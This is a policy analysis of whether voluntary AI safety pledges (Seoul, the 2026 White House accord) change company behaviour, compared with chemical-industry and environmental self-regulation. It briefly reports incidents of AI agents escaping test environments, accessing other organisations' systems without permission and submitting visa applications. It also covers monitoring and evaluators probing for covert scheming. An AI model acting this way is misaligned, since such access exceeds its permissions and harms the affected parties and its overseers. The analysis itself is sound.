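The review before Bletchley supports the same conclusion. It found Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI clearly ahead of Amazon and Meta in October 2023, and Wang and colleagues found the same four in front at the end of 2024. Lasting differences between companies in money, staff and attitudes to risk could produce this pattern even if the commitments changed nothing. The commitments could also have raised all six companies' scores by a similar amount, which a ranking would not show.

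Wang and colleagues recommend that signatories publish a report six months after making a commitment, stating what they did about each part of it. They hope this would help show whether companies changed their conduct or only described what they would have done anyway. To show that, companies would also need to record their practices before signing, and someone independent would have to check both the record and the report.

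## Cases in which AI companies' pledges came under pressure

Case reports can show what a company did when a pledge became hard to keep, but not how often companies keep their pledges. Journalists and campaigners write about missed deadlines and weakened policies, and hardly anyone reports that a company ran a test it had promised to run. Even if companies kept 95 of every 100 promises, most coverage would be about the other five. Outsiders also rarely see companies make these decisions, so the dates and wording in the cases below are much more certain than the motives.

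### Google's late model card

On 25 March 2025, Google let anyone use Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental for free. It was arguably the most capable model then available, but Google did not publish a model card, a report on a model's properties and safety tests. On 3 April, Google's head of product for Gemini told TechCrunch that the company had not published one because it considered the release "experimental". Six days later, a spokesperson told Fortune that Google had tested the model internally before releasing it. Google did not answer the magazine's questions about whether the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, had taken part in the testing.

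Google published the card on 16 April, 22 days after the release, without mentioning outside testing. On 28 April it added a reference to "third party external testers" but did not name them. This chronology comes from *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, a briefing by PauseAI, which campaigns to halt development of the most powerful AI. In August, sixty British lawmakers signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google denied this and said outside testers, including the UK institute, had checked the model. But it also said it had shared the model with the institute only after the March release.

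Whether Google broke its Seoul commitments depends on which part of the text one reads. The preamble includes a promise to "publicly report model or system capabilities" but sets no deadline, so a model card published three weeks late doesn't break that promise.

Clause I required Google to assess the model's risks before deploying it, and Google said that it had. The clause doesn't require companies to publish the assessment before release, and PauseAI accuses Google only of violating its "spirit". PauseAI's quotation also leaves out some words that help Google. Under the full text, companies should consider "internal and external evaluations as appropriate", which gives them considerable room to decide how much outside testing a model needs.

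The "experimental" label is a poor defence, because a company that lets anyone use a model has deployed it. According to PauseAI, the Preview version that Google released with the card in April was essentially the same model.

Google's position is weakest on clause VIII, which required it to explain "how, if at all" outsiders such as governments take part in assessing its models' risks. Google could have complied by saying that no government had tested the model before release, but it left the question open for months, even after reporters had asked. It might reply that the clause has no deadline and doesn't clearly require a separate explanation for each model. That reading is possible, but it makes the promise much less useful, because a company could delay its explanation until lawmakers complained, as sixty did in this case.

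So Google probably complied with the letter of clause I and broke clause VIII for several months. No official body was responsible for deciding this, and Google faced no penalty. Google published the card a week after Fortune's questions, though it may always have planned to do so with the Preview version. When Google launched Gemini 3 in November 2025, it named several outside testers and said the UK institute had received early access. The dispute may have contributed to that change, but nobody outside Google can tell how much.

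### OpenAI and Anthropic rewrite their frameworks

A company can also avoid breaking a promise by changing it first. The Seoul commitments allow this as long as the company publishes the change and its reasons.

In December 2023 OpenAI published the first version of its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, which allowed it to deploy a model only if the risk remaining after safeguards was "medium" or lower. In April 2025 it added that "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

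OpenAI's reason was that a rival's unprotected model would raise the risk to the world whatever OpenAI did, limiting what its own safeguards could achieve. This is reasonable for misuse, because refusing to help criminals prevents less harm if they can already get the same help from an unprotected model. It is much less convincing for loss of control, since one company's uncontrolled model doesn't make another company's any safer.

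Critics also worried about what OpenAI had removed. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, pointed out that it had dropped a general requirement to test fine-tuned models, which are given extra training for a particular purpose, and had not listed this among its changes.

Google made its safeguards depend on other companies before OpenAI did. In February 2025, just in time for the Seoul deadline, it wrote that its adoption of its own protocols "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols". Meta's framework, from the same month, limits some security measures to what is "commercially practicable". Such clauses matter most when several companies have them. If each may relax its safeguards when a rival does, one careless release could lead all of them to do so, and each could still say that it had followed its framework. In the earlier worked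 example, a rival's breach made a promise harder to keep until the company broke it. With a clause like OpenAI's, the company could have done the same thing without breaking a promise.

OpenAI's conditions give outsiders something to check, because it promised to announce any adjustment and a secret one would be a clear breach. It appears never to have announced an adjustment. But OpenAI itself would decide whether a rival's model was dangerous enough to justify one.

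Anthropic made a larger change. In its September 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, it promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it couldn't meet the safety procedures required for a model's level of danger. In the February 2026 version, it separated the measures it would take alone from those it thought the whole industry should adopt, and moved much of the strictest material into the second group. It also set targets for its own safety work, calling them "public goals" rather than "hard commitments". It still promised to delay development, but only if it believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

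Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, this "could result in a world that is less safe", because the least careful companies would set the pace of AI development. It added that tests often couldn't show clearly whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, and that a company could hardly reach the highest levels of security without government help. In return, it promised regular reports on the risks of its models, with outside review in some cases.

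Chris Painter of METR saw the change as a sign that methods for assessing and reducing risk were not keeping up with what the models could do. He worried that, without fixed triggers, danger could grow gradually and never set off an alarm.

Anthropic's argument about competitors may well be correct, but it could have made the same argument in 2023. A promise to pause is useful only if the company keeps it when rivals don't pause, since a company whose rivals had all stopped would lose little by stopping too. Anthropic's best answer is that it had expected its example to lead other companies and governments to adopt similar rules, and by 2026 most of them had not. That explains why it changed its mind, but it also means that people who relied on the original promise were relying on a forecast of what other companies would do.

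The old policy did affect at least one release. In May 2025, Anthropic put stricter safeguards on Claude Opus 4 because it couldn't rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. These safeguards cost money and sometimes block harmless questions. But about a week before Anthropic had to meet the security standard that went with them, it narrowed the standard to exclude theft by employees who already had access to systems that process the model's weights.

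### xAI's draft

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, published an eight-page draft framework on 10 February 2025, as the Paris summit opened. It was on time only if a draft counts. The draft applied to unspecified future models that xAI was not yet developing, so it placed no limits on the company's current products. The Midas Project also found that xAI had not explained how it would choose and apply safeguards, which clause III requires.

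In the draft, xAI said it would publish a revised version within three months, which made the new deadline 10 May. xAI let the date pass without comment, and The Midas Project drew attention to it. In July, xAI released Grok 4, its most capable model so far, without a model card. Safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly criticised the release, which is unusual among competitors. xAI published the finished framework and a model card for Grok 4 on 20 August, more than three months after the deadline.

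xAI gave no public reason for the delay, so the company's side of this case is mostly missing. A small safety staff and a fast release schedule could explain it as well as indifference could. Either way, the framework evidently didn't have to be ready before xAI released a new frontier model.

The finished version was more specific in places, but not always demanding. One condition for deploying a model was that it be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models state things they don't believe. Anyone with access to the model could check this, but a model that lied in 45% of cases would meet the condition.

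The Seoul deadline probably led xAI to publish something in February, because the timing is hard to explain otherwise, but it had no visible effect on the release of Grok 4. Critics could point to two exact deadlines, the second of which xAI missed by 102 days. This delay is easier to prove than anything in the dispute over Gemini, although Google's safety record is generally better.

### The White House Joint Commitment

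In the most recent case, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts other developers' models. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes this as the event that set off the latest push for safety. He also cites a New York Times report, based on company emails, that OpenAI had ignored staff warnings about the security of its models months earlier. If the report is right, staff objections failed as a check on the company, even though OpenAI had already promised at Seoul to make named people responsible for safety.

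Anthropic and Meta had problems similar to OpenAI's. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Anthropic had disclosed four cases in which its Claude models accessed other organisations' systems without permission, and that Meta had disclosed an incident during testing.

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI, by then part of Musk's company SpaceX, signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities at the White House. The document is also known as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, after the administration's preferred term for AI. It is two pages long, and one page is signatures. The signatories said that every company is responsible for developing its technology safely and "in a way that builds trust with customers and the public", according to Free Press Journal's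 *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*. Each company that trains and deploys frontier models should have:

- internal controls that monitor the models' capabilities and alignment (whether they act as their developers intend) during training and deployment, and ensure that they do not hack or access systems in unintended ways
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work and that someone fixes any problems
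- an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the same thing
- an independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from all of them and ensures that the company acts on what they find.

The first point responds to the incidents and covers something the Seoul text handled poorly. Seoul signatories promised to assess risks before deployment, but during training only "as appropriate", even though a model can break into someone's systems before the company releases it. The point about auditors is also stronger than Seoul's clause VIII, which requires no outside involvement. But this declaration's signatories set no danger thresholds and did not promise to stop.

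Trump called the accord "morally binding". He praised the companies' "self-policing" and said he would appoint someone to oversee the agreement, along with a committee of about ten people. But the White House announced no way to enforce it, as Duball notes, and no penalty for breaking it. The companies were already taking some of the agreed steps or had promised to (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said on the day of the signing that the company sometimes chose not to train a model. The day before, it had halted the rollout of a new one over safety concerns. A safety pledge should produce costly decisions like this, but OpenAI made this one before it signed the accord.

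Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord doesn't define who may carry out an assessment, what makes auditors independent or how they should handle conflicts of interest. A company could hire a firm that had helped to design the controls, agree on a narrow scope and publish a favourable report. Desai runs a company that sells accredited AI assessments and would benefit from stricter rules about who is qualified, but her objection is sound because two companies could both keep the accord's promise with assessments of very different quality.

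### From signatures to deadlines

The accord contained no dates. In October, the White House task force that oversees it, chaired by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, told the companies to report incidents. It warned that it would not tolerate "a failure to take responsibility", according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). The immediate cause was another incident at Anthropic, in which a model under test submitted visa applications, according to a State Department spokesman cited in *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026).

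The companies accepted deadlines at a meeting with the task force on 3 December, more than two months after the signing. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them from the White House's statement:

| What each company agreed to do | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Set up a team of its own staff to watch over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
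| Engage an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Put minimum internal standards for the controls into effect | 31 January 2027 |
| "Aim" to have independent board members meet and review compliance | 31 January 2027 |

Dates make the promises easier to check, as they did at Seoul. Outsiders should be able to see whether a company has named an auditor by New Year, but they will find it harder to judge the "minimum internal standards", because each company can apparently set its own. A company only has to "aim" to hold the board meeting, according to the White House wording quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, so it could miss that date without breaking the pledge. The companies also set no date for the auditors to finish their work or publish anything.

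Reports differ on how firm the deadlines are. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, calls them binding, while Stan writes that the pledges remain voluntary. LaCasse adds that nobody knows what will happen to a company that misses a deadline, so in practice the two accounts are close.

### What OpenAI has delivered

None of the deadlines had passed by early December 2026, so it's too soon to say whether the companies will meet them. The clearest evidence that a company is acting on its pledges comes from OpenAI. On 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, it announced agreements with four outside organisations: METR; Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour; Transluce, which builds tools for examining AI systems; and Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models. Their staff will work with some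 of OpenAI's unreleased models, training data and monitoring records.

*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes the terms on which Apollo and METR will evaluate OpenAI. Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months, and will publish two reports on whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. METR can set its own priorities within that run, but won't cover other runs in this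 first phase.

These terms address some of Desai's concerns, since readers will know what the assessors examined and what OpenAI withheld. Goodfire's independence is more doubtful. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire refused. He takes the refusal as a good sign about Goodfire's motives, but it is still awkward for an independent assessor to work for a possible buyer.

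OpenAI presents the programme as a way of meeting its commitments under the accord. Mowshowitz finds that plausible, and the accord allows an "evaluator" in place of an auditor. But on 12 September, seventeen days before the signing, Altman had made a stronger promise, to match Anthropic's pledge to let independent evaluators work inside the company with the same access as employees. Safety researchers told NPR that the new programme falls far short of that promise (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026).

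OpenAI therefore appears to be keeping the promise it made to the White House while falling short of the one Altman made on his own. Its announcement of the programme mentioned the accord but not Altman's pledge, and Mowshowitz reads the omission as a retreat. A weak joint promise may do some harm here, because a company that has made a stronger promise can cite the weaker one and say it has complied. OpenAI describes the programme as a first phase and may widen access later. Even the restricted version seems to give outsiders a closer look at a frontier company's training than anything that followed from Seoul.

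The order of events also makes it hard to credit the White House accord for the programme. Altman was responding to Anthropic's earlier pledge, so competition for a reputation for safety had already moved OpenAI towards outside evaluators before either company signed the accord.

### When a pledge changed a decision

The clearest case of a pledge changing a decision is Anthropic's use of stricter safeguards on Claude Opus 4. Anthropic had written down in advance what it would do if it couldn't rule out a particular danger, and then did most of it. The company had made that pledge on its own, before the Seoul summit. The summit's main contribution in these cases was a deadline, which probably prompted xAI to produce a draft. None of the four cases clearly shows a company holding back a frontier model because of a joint declaration, although a company that did so might not announce it.

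Pledges more often gave critics a standard to cite. The sixty lawmakers could quote a clause of the Seoul commitments, where otherwise they could only have said that Google should have been more open, and Google had to answer and reveal when the UK institute had received the model. The Midas Project could likewise hold xAI to a date. Having a standard to cite helped critics least with OpenAI and Anthropic. Both companies published their changes, as the Seoul commitments require, so critics could object to the new terms but couldn't show that making the changes was a breach.

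Critics can hold a company to its chief executive's public statements as well as to summit agreements. They used Altman's September pledge against OpenAI just as they had used a formal text against Google, and his pledge was more demanding than the accord.

The accord has not yet clearly changed anything at OpenAI or Anthropic, because both had already promised outside evaluators. Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX will be a better test. If they hire credible auditors by 31 December and let them publish their findings, that will be stronger evidence that the accord changed what companies do.

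## Measured effects of codes and voluntary programmes outside AI

So few companies build frontier AI that researchers learn little by comparing those that signed a declaration with those that didn't. Other fields offer much larger samples. In some studies, researchers showed ethics codes or oaths to randomly chosen people and compared their choices with those of people who hadn't seen them. In others, they followed thousands of factories whose owners did or didn't join a voluntary programme. Researchers can use these comparisons to estimate what people or companies would have done without the promise. The estimates for factories are less certain because companies chose whether to join.

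### Ethics codes

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main professional society for computing, publishes a code of ethics to guide software developers' decisions. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, tested its effect on 63 students and 105 professional developers. Participants imagined they had just joined a company as lead developer and faced 11 dilemmas, most adapted from questions programmers had posted online. About half read that the company's culture rested on strong ethical standards, while the rest read that it rested on the ACM code and saw a short version of the code with a link to the full text.

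Seeing the code made no statistically significant difference to students' or professionals' answers on any dilemma. One dilemma resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which diesel cars emitted less pollution when their software detected an official test. Among professionals, 21 of the 49 who had seen the code (43%) were willing to write the test-evading software, compared with 21 of the 56 who hadn't (38%).

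With only about 50 professionals in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only very large effects, of roughly 27 percentage points or more on a single dilemma. It also measured only what people said they would do. Because the control group had read about ethical standards too, the experiment compared a specific code with general encouragement rather than with no guidance. McNamara and colleagues point out that several earlier experiments in other fields found fewer unethical choices among people who had a code, while others found no effect.

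Knowing about a real scandal seemed to matter more. None of the 19 students who recognised the Volkswagen story would have written the software, and students who didn't mention it were significantly more willing to write it. The study didn't randomise who knew about the scandal, so the students who did may have differed in other ways. If knowing about it did cause the difference, accounts of actual AI incidents might influence a company's engineers more than a list of principles would.

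### Oaths and signatures

An honesty oath is a promise to be honest, made just before a task in which a person could gain by cheating. *Effectiveness of ex ante honesty oaths in reducing dishonesty depends on content* (Zickfeld, Ścigała and colleagues, 2024) tested such oaths with 21,506 people in Britain and the United States, who played an online game in which they could gain real money by evading tax. Some players took no oath, and the others took one of 21 oaths that 44 experts had proposed and selected.

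Ten of the oaths raised tax compliance by 4.5 to 8.5 percentage points, and the other eleven had no statistically significant effect. Neither experts nor laypeople could reliably predict the best wordings, although the experts did somewhat better, according to the Prague University of Economics and Business's *Management summary* of the study.

So an unenforceable promise can change behaviour, but often doesn't, and even specialists are poor at predicting which wording will work. Negotiators of AI declarations choose wording that everyone will accept, and apparently never test its effect. Conditions are also less favourable for these declarations than for the oath in the game. A player took the oath personally, moments before being tempted to break it, and stood to gain only a small sum by doing so. In an AI company, the chief executive signs, other people decide months later whether to run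 a test, and the gain from skipping it may be enormous.

A better-known claim about signatures has been discredited. *Signing at the Beginning Makes Ethics Salient* (Shu, Mazar and colleagues, 2012) reported that people fill in forms more honestly if they sign at the top instead of the bottom. In one of its experiments, customers of a car insurer seemed to admit to driving more miles when they signed first. Government agencies adopted the idea, which cost almost nothing. In 2020, the original researchers and two colleagues published six new studies, including a direct replication with 1,235 people, and found no effect. The next year, three researchers who run the blog Data Colada showed that somebody had fabricated the insurance data, and the journal retracted the 2012 paper.

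### Responsible Care after Bhopal

In December 1984, gas escaped from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. Public trust in the American chemical industry was already falling, and the disaster reduced it further. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%, and the unfavourable share rose from 40% to 58%, according to industry figures that King and Lenox cite in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). Most people didn't distinguish between chemical companies, so an accident at a careless company also hurt careful ones.

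The Chemical Manufacturers Association responded in October 1989 with Responsible Care, a code that all its members had to adopt. The association wanted members to become safer and cleaner, and expected public opinion to improve as a result. Jennifer Nash, who has studied such codes, observes that trade associations adopt them in industries that people consider untrustworthy or inherently unsafe.

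Responsible Care had ten principles and six codes covering more than 100 management practices. The programme required companies to have certain procedures and staff, but not to achieve any particular result. For example, members had to make "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases", but each company chose its own target, and King and Lenox note that it could comply by using less paper in its offices. Companies assessed their own progress every year and sent the association a report signed by the chief executive. Outsiders didn't have to verify the report. The association could expel a member but had never done so, and one of its directors called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The Seoul commitments have much the same design, since each company sets its own danger thresholds and decides whether it has stayed below them.

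American factories must report their toxic emissions to a public register, the Toxics Release Inventory. King and Lenox used these reports to compare members with non-members at 3,606 facilities from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They predicted each facility's emissions from its size and type of production, and scored it by how far its actual emissions were above or below the prediction.

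Companies that joined tended to pollute more than others in the same line of business, and in the main analysis they improved more slowly than non-members. The difference in pace was no longer statistically significant once King and Lenox allowed for lasting differences between companies, but none of their models showed members improving faster.

Emissions across the industry fell by nearly half in this period, so a member could truthfully have advertised large cuts. After 1990, non-members began cutting emissions faster, while members continued at about their earlier pace. King and Lenox suggest that Responsible Care may have turned outside attention towards the companies that hadn't joined. If so, the programme reduced pollution by non-members, which a comparison of the two groups would count against it.

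Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, covered more years than the earlier study, following 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001, and dealt more thoroughly with companies' reasons for joining. They looked for influences on a company's decision to join that shouldn't affect pollution at the plant being studied. For example, if Dow Chemical joined Responsible Care partly because of political pressure over a plant in New Jersey, its plant in Louisiana would become a member too, even though nothing about Louisiana led to the decision. Comparing plants like the one in Louisiana with similar non-member plants gives better evidence of what membership does.

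By this method, membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%. Pollution at all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase cancelled out roughly three and a half years of that decline. Companies may have made less effort because membership protected them from criticism, a protection King and Lenox compare to insurance. The estimate depends on the assumption that cleaning up one plant doesn't make it cheaper to clean up another owned by the same company, which may not always be true. The finding that members didn't become cleaner than non-members is therefore more reliable than the exact figure, especially as two teams reached it by different methods.

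### How selection bias works

Selection bias arises when the companies that join a programme already differ from those that don't, in ways that also affect the result. An earlier draft by Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, shows how much this can matter. It used a smaller sample of 2,735 plants and measured toxicity-weighted air pollution per employee. The same plants give three quite different pictures of Responsible Care:

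| How members compare with non-members | Result |
|---|---|
| Simple trends, about 1990 to 2000 | Members' pollution fell by 11.8% a year, non-members' by 2.6% |
| Level of pollution, allowing for visible differences such as plant size and industry | Members polluted about 20% more |
| Level of pollution, also allowing for companies' reasons for joining | Members polluted somewhere between 2% less and 12% more |

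If a member and a non-member both started at 100 units of pollution and followed the trends in the first row for ten years, the member would end at 28 units and the non-member at 77. Membership may not explain the whole gap, because members' plants were larger and more polluting to begin with, and a dirty plant usually has more cheap improvements left to make.

Comparing plants that look alike removes that advantage, but companies that found it hard to cut pollution may have joined to seem greener. The estimate in the second row would then wrongly count their difficulties as an effect of the programme. Once Gamper-Rabindran and Finger corrected for this, they couldn't distinguish the effect of joining from zero.

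Among AI companies, selection bias probably works in the opposite direction, because the early signatories seem to have been the more careful ones. Simply comparing signatories with other developers would therefore tend to make the commitments look more effective than they were.

### Accidents, auditors and inspectors

Responsible Care may have done better at preventing accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, estimate that membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants a year, a 69% reduction. This is the best evidence from the chemical industry that a code without penalties can change what companies do.

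The size of the effect is uncertain. Matching members with similar non-members instead gave an estimated reduction of only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. For the kinds of accident that the codes address most directly, the estimated reduction from membership was 5.75 a year per 100 plants. That is more than the estimated reduction for all accidents together, which would make sense only if other accidents had become more common or the estimates are imprecise.

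A code might plausibly prevent accidents but not pollution. An explosion can destroy a company's own plant and kill its workers, so the company gains from copying a safer method. Routine emissions mostly harm other people, who may never trace the damage to its source. By the same reasoning, AI companies should be fairly willing to adopt each other's defences against model theft, but much less willing to delay a profitable model because of risks to everybody else.

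The early studies led many people to conclude that Responsible Care needed outside checks. In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, Andrew King later listed features that effective programmes share, including pressure from campaign groups or a threat of regulation, clear and impartial evaluation, and often checks by third parties. From 2005, the chemical association required its members to obtain certification from independent auditors.

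Two studies of voluntary programmes found no change after third-party certification that could be distinguished from chance. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared emissions at 821 member and non-member plants between 1996 and 2010. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) examined the number and severity of accidents at 1,136 facilities over the same years.

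Certification may have achieved little because auditors checked that a company had a system for setting and reviewing environmental goals, not that its emissions were below any particular level. The auditors that AI companies promised to hire under the White House accord could make the same mistake if they confirm that controls are documented but never try to defeat them.

Outside certification has looked more useful in other settings. Potoski and Prakash (2005), in *Covenants with Weak Swords*, found that American facilities certified under ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management, reduced their emissions more than uncertified ones. Like the chemical industry's audits, ISO 14001 certification covers management systems rather than results, so the form of the audit can't fully explain that industry's disappointing results.

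Membership in the chemical industry's voluntary code did change how officials treated companies. Li and Khanna (2018), in *Does Voluntary Self-Regulation Provide Regulatory Relief?*, found that members had fewer planned inspections than non-members, and possibly more lenient ones. They focused on planned inspections because a facility's current performance doesn't trigger them. Inspectors may have had some grounds for this if members had fewer accidents, but members' plants were polluting at least as much as comparable ones. If trusting a company means checking it less often, the code raised officials' trust in members without clear evidence that they had earned it.

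### The 33/50 programme

In 1991, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) invited companies to help cut national emissions of 17 toxic chemicals from 1988 levels by 33% by 1992 and 50% by 1995. About 1,300 companies joined. They didn't have to accept individual targets and faced no penalty for dropping out, but the EPA gave them certificates and named them in its reports. In its final record of the programme, the EPA (1999) said the goals had been "met and exceeded", with emissions halved by 1994, a year early.

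The 1988 baseline overstates the programme's effect, because the programme began three years later. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the figures when the total reduction had reached 40%. Its report, *Toxic Substances* (1994), found that 40% of that reduction had happened before the programme existed and that 26% had come from companies that never joined.

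If emissions in 1988 were 100 units, they then fell by 40, of which 16 came before the programme started, so the programme could account for at most 24. Companies outside the programme made 10.4 units of the total cut. If they made all those cuts after the launch, participants cut only 13.6 units after it. If they made them all before the launch, participants cut the full 24. Of the total 40% fall, the programme could therefore have directly achieved at most between 14 and 24 percentage points by then.

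Even that overstates the programme's effect, since participants would have made some of these cuts anyway. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, and the 1990 Clean Air Act amendments required companies to reduce some of the same chemicals. Vidovic and Khanna (2007), in *Can voluntary pollution prevention programs fulfill their promises?*, concluded that the fall in emissions between 1991 and 1995 came from an independent trend, not the programme.

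Whether the programme appears to have reduced emissions depends on which companies are compared. Among all the companies the EPA invited, participants cut their emissions by 41.8% between 1991 and 1995, and non-participants by 30.4%. Among the 368 publicly traded companies that Vidovic and Khanna studied in *Is Voluntary Pollution Abatement in the Absence of a Carrot or Stick Effective?* (2011), the cuts were 42.4% and 43.6% respectively. Participants had also been making larger cuts than non-participants before the programme began.

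Vidovic and Khanna then compared 126 plants that had made their own commitment with 1,908 that hadn't, all owned by companies that had joined. Making a commitment was not associated with lower emissions. This test may be too strict, because a company's promise could have led it to clean up plants that had made no separate commitment. Other researchers, including Khanna and Damon in 1999, found that joining reduced emissions. The programme may well have reduced emissions, but by far less than the EPA's headline implied.

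The same problem affects promises about greenhouse gases. In 1995, German industry associations issued a Declaration on Global Warming Prevention, with voluntary targets for cutting fuel use by up to 20% from 1987 levels by 2005. They had met most of the targets by 2000. According to Resources' *How Well Do Voluntary Environmental Programs Really Work?*, a summary of case studies from several countries, this wasn't much of an achievement. The cement industry, the only one with enough historical data to check, had improved its fuel efficiency at about the same rate as over the previous two decades, so it had promised to do roughly what it was already doing.

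### The UN Global Compact

The United Nations launched the Global Compact in 2000 to encourage companies to respect broad principles on human rights, labour and the environment. It later added a principle on corruption. Of these programmes, it is probably the most similar in form to an AI declaration. Members endorse the principles and report on their progress every year. The Compact removes companies that stop reporting, but it doesn't investigate whether a member's conduct matches its report.

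Berliner and Prakash (2015), in *"Bluewashing" the Firm?*, compared members of the UN Global Compact with non-members among about 3,000 American companies from 2000 to 2010, using several methods to correct for selection bias. They separated superficial aspects of human rights and environmental performance from more fundamental ones that cost more to improve. Members improved only on the superficial aspects and did worse than non-members on the costly ones. Berliner and Prakash conclude that members gained goodwill by joining while avoiding the expensive changes.

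Assessors score AI companies mostly on what the companies publish. If AI companies behaved like members of the Compact, their scores could rise after a summit while their riskiest decisions stayed the same.

### What the more successful programmes had in common

Programmes with stronger incentives have generally done better, though none of them transformed an industry:

| Programme | What members had to do | Penalty or outside pressure | Measured effect |
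|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care before certification | Follow management codes and set their own targets | Possible expulsion, never used | Pollution no lower than at comparable plants; probably fewer accidents |
| Responsible Care from 2005 | Also have auditors certify their management systems | Independent audits | No detectable further change |
| 33/50 | Help to meet a national target | Public emissions data; no penalty | Disputed, and well below the official figure |
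| UN Global Compact | Endorse principles and report every year | Removal for not reporting | Superficial improvements only |
| German industry declaration | Meet targets that industry chose | None at first | Cement's progress no faster than before |
| Danish energy agreements | Complete verified energy audits and make investments that would pay for themselves | Repayment of a tax rebate | Energy savings of about 2% to 8% |

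Measurable targets, such as the German ones, help outsiders to judge a programme, but they change conduct only if they require more than companies already plan to do. Nicole Darnall and Stephen Sides pooled nine studies of voluntary environmental programmes, and Darnall linked the disappointing results partly to weak goals. "Specific and challenging goals result in a higher performance," she says in Environmental Protection's *Study* (2008). An AI company's promise to publish a framework is specific but not very challenging. The Seoul promise to stop at a threshold would be both specific and challenging if somebody other than the company set the threshold.

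Outside verification has a mixed record, as the chemical industry and ISO 14001 show. It seems most likely to help when the verifier measures the harm itself and someone acts on a bad result.

Expulsion is hard to assess because associations almost never use it. Antitrust law often limits how far competitors may punish one another, and a trade association loses influence and membership fees when a large company leaves. King and Lenox found a more effective arrangement in the American nuclear industry. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, nuclear plant operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect one another. The institute twice disclosed its assessment of a plant to the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which ordered a shutdown in one case. The political scientist Joseph Rees, whose work King and Lenox draw on, calls the commission a "regulatory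 gorilla in the closet" and credits the institute with greatly reducing the risk of accidents.

A credible threat of law probably explains part of that success, but comparing a programme's members with non-members can easily miss its effect. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of EPA Voluntary Programs* (2014) examines a programme for metal finishers that began while the industry faced a real prospect of new rules. Such a threat applies to members and non-members alike. If it leads all of them to clean up, the comparison will show no benefit from joining.

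Denmark used a more direct incentive. Companies that used a lot of energy got back almost all of a new tax if they signed an energy-saving agreement, and had to repay the full rebate if they broke it. The savings were still modest. Across the energy and climate programmes in the *Resources* summary, effects were below 10% and typically around 5%. Stronger incentives increased the effect on each company only slightly but persuaded many more companies to join. The summary concludes that voluntary programmes can be worthwhile where binding rules would be slow or lack political support, but are hard to defend where a government wants major changes in behaviour.

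### Where the comparison with AI is weak

A study like King and Lenox's is impossible for frontier AI at present. Chemical regulators could count emissions at thousands of factories every year, but governments keep no similar records for AI, and the harms that most concern the Seoul signatories are so rare or so new that counting them would tell us little. Seoul also left few companies to compare the signatories with. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger describe this problem in industries dominated by a few companies, where almost all of them tend to adopt a code at the same time.

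AI also changes faster than the chemical industry, so a commitment might no longer exist by the time researchers had measured its effect. The Responsible Care studies needed about ten years of data on plants that kept making similar products. AI companies release new models every few months, and Anthropic and OpenAI have both rewritten important parts of their safety frameworks within three years of first publishing them.

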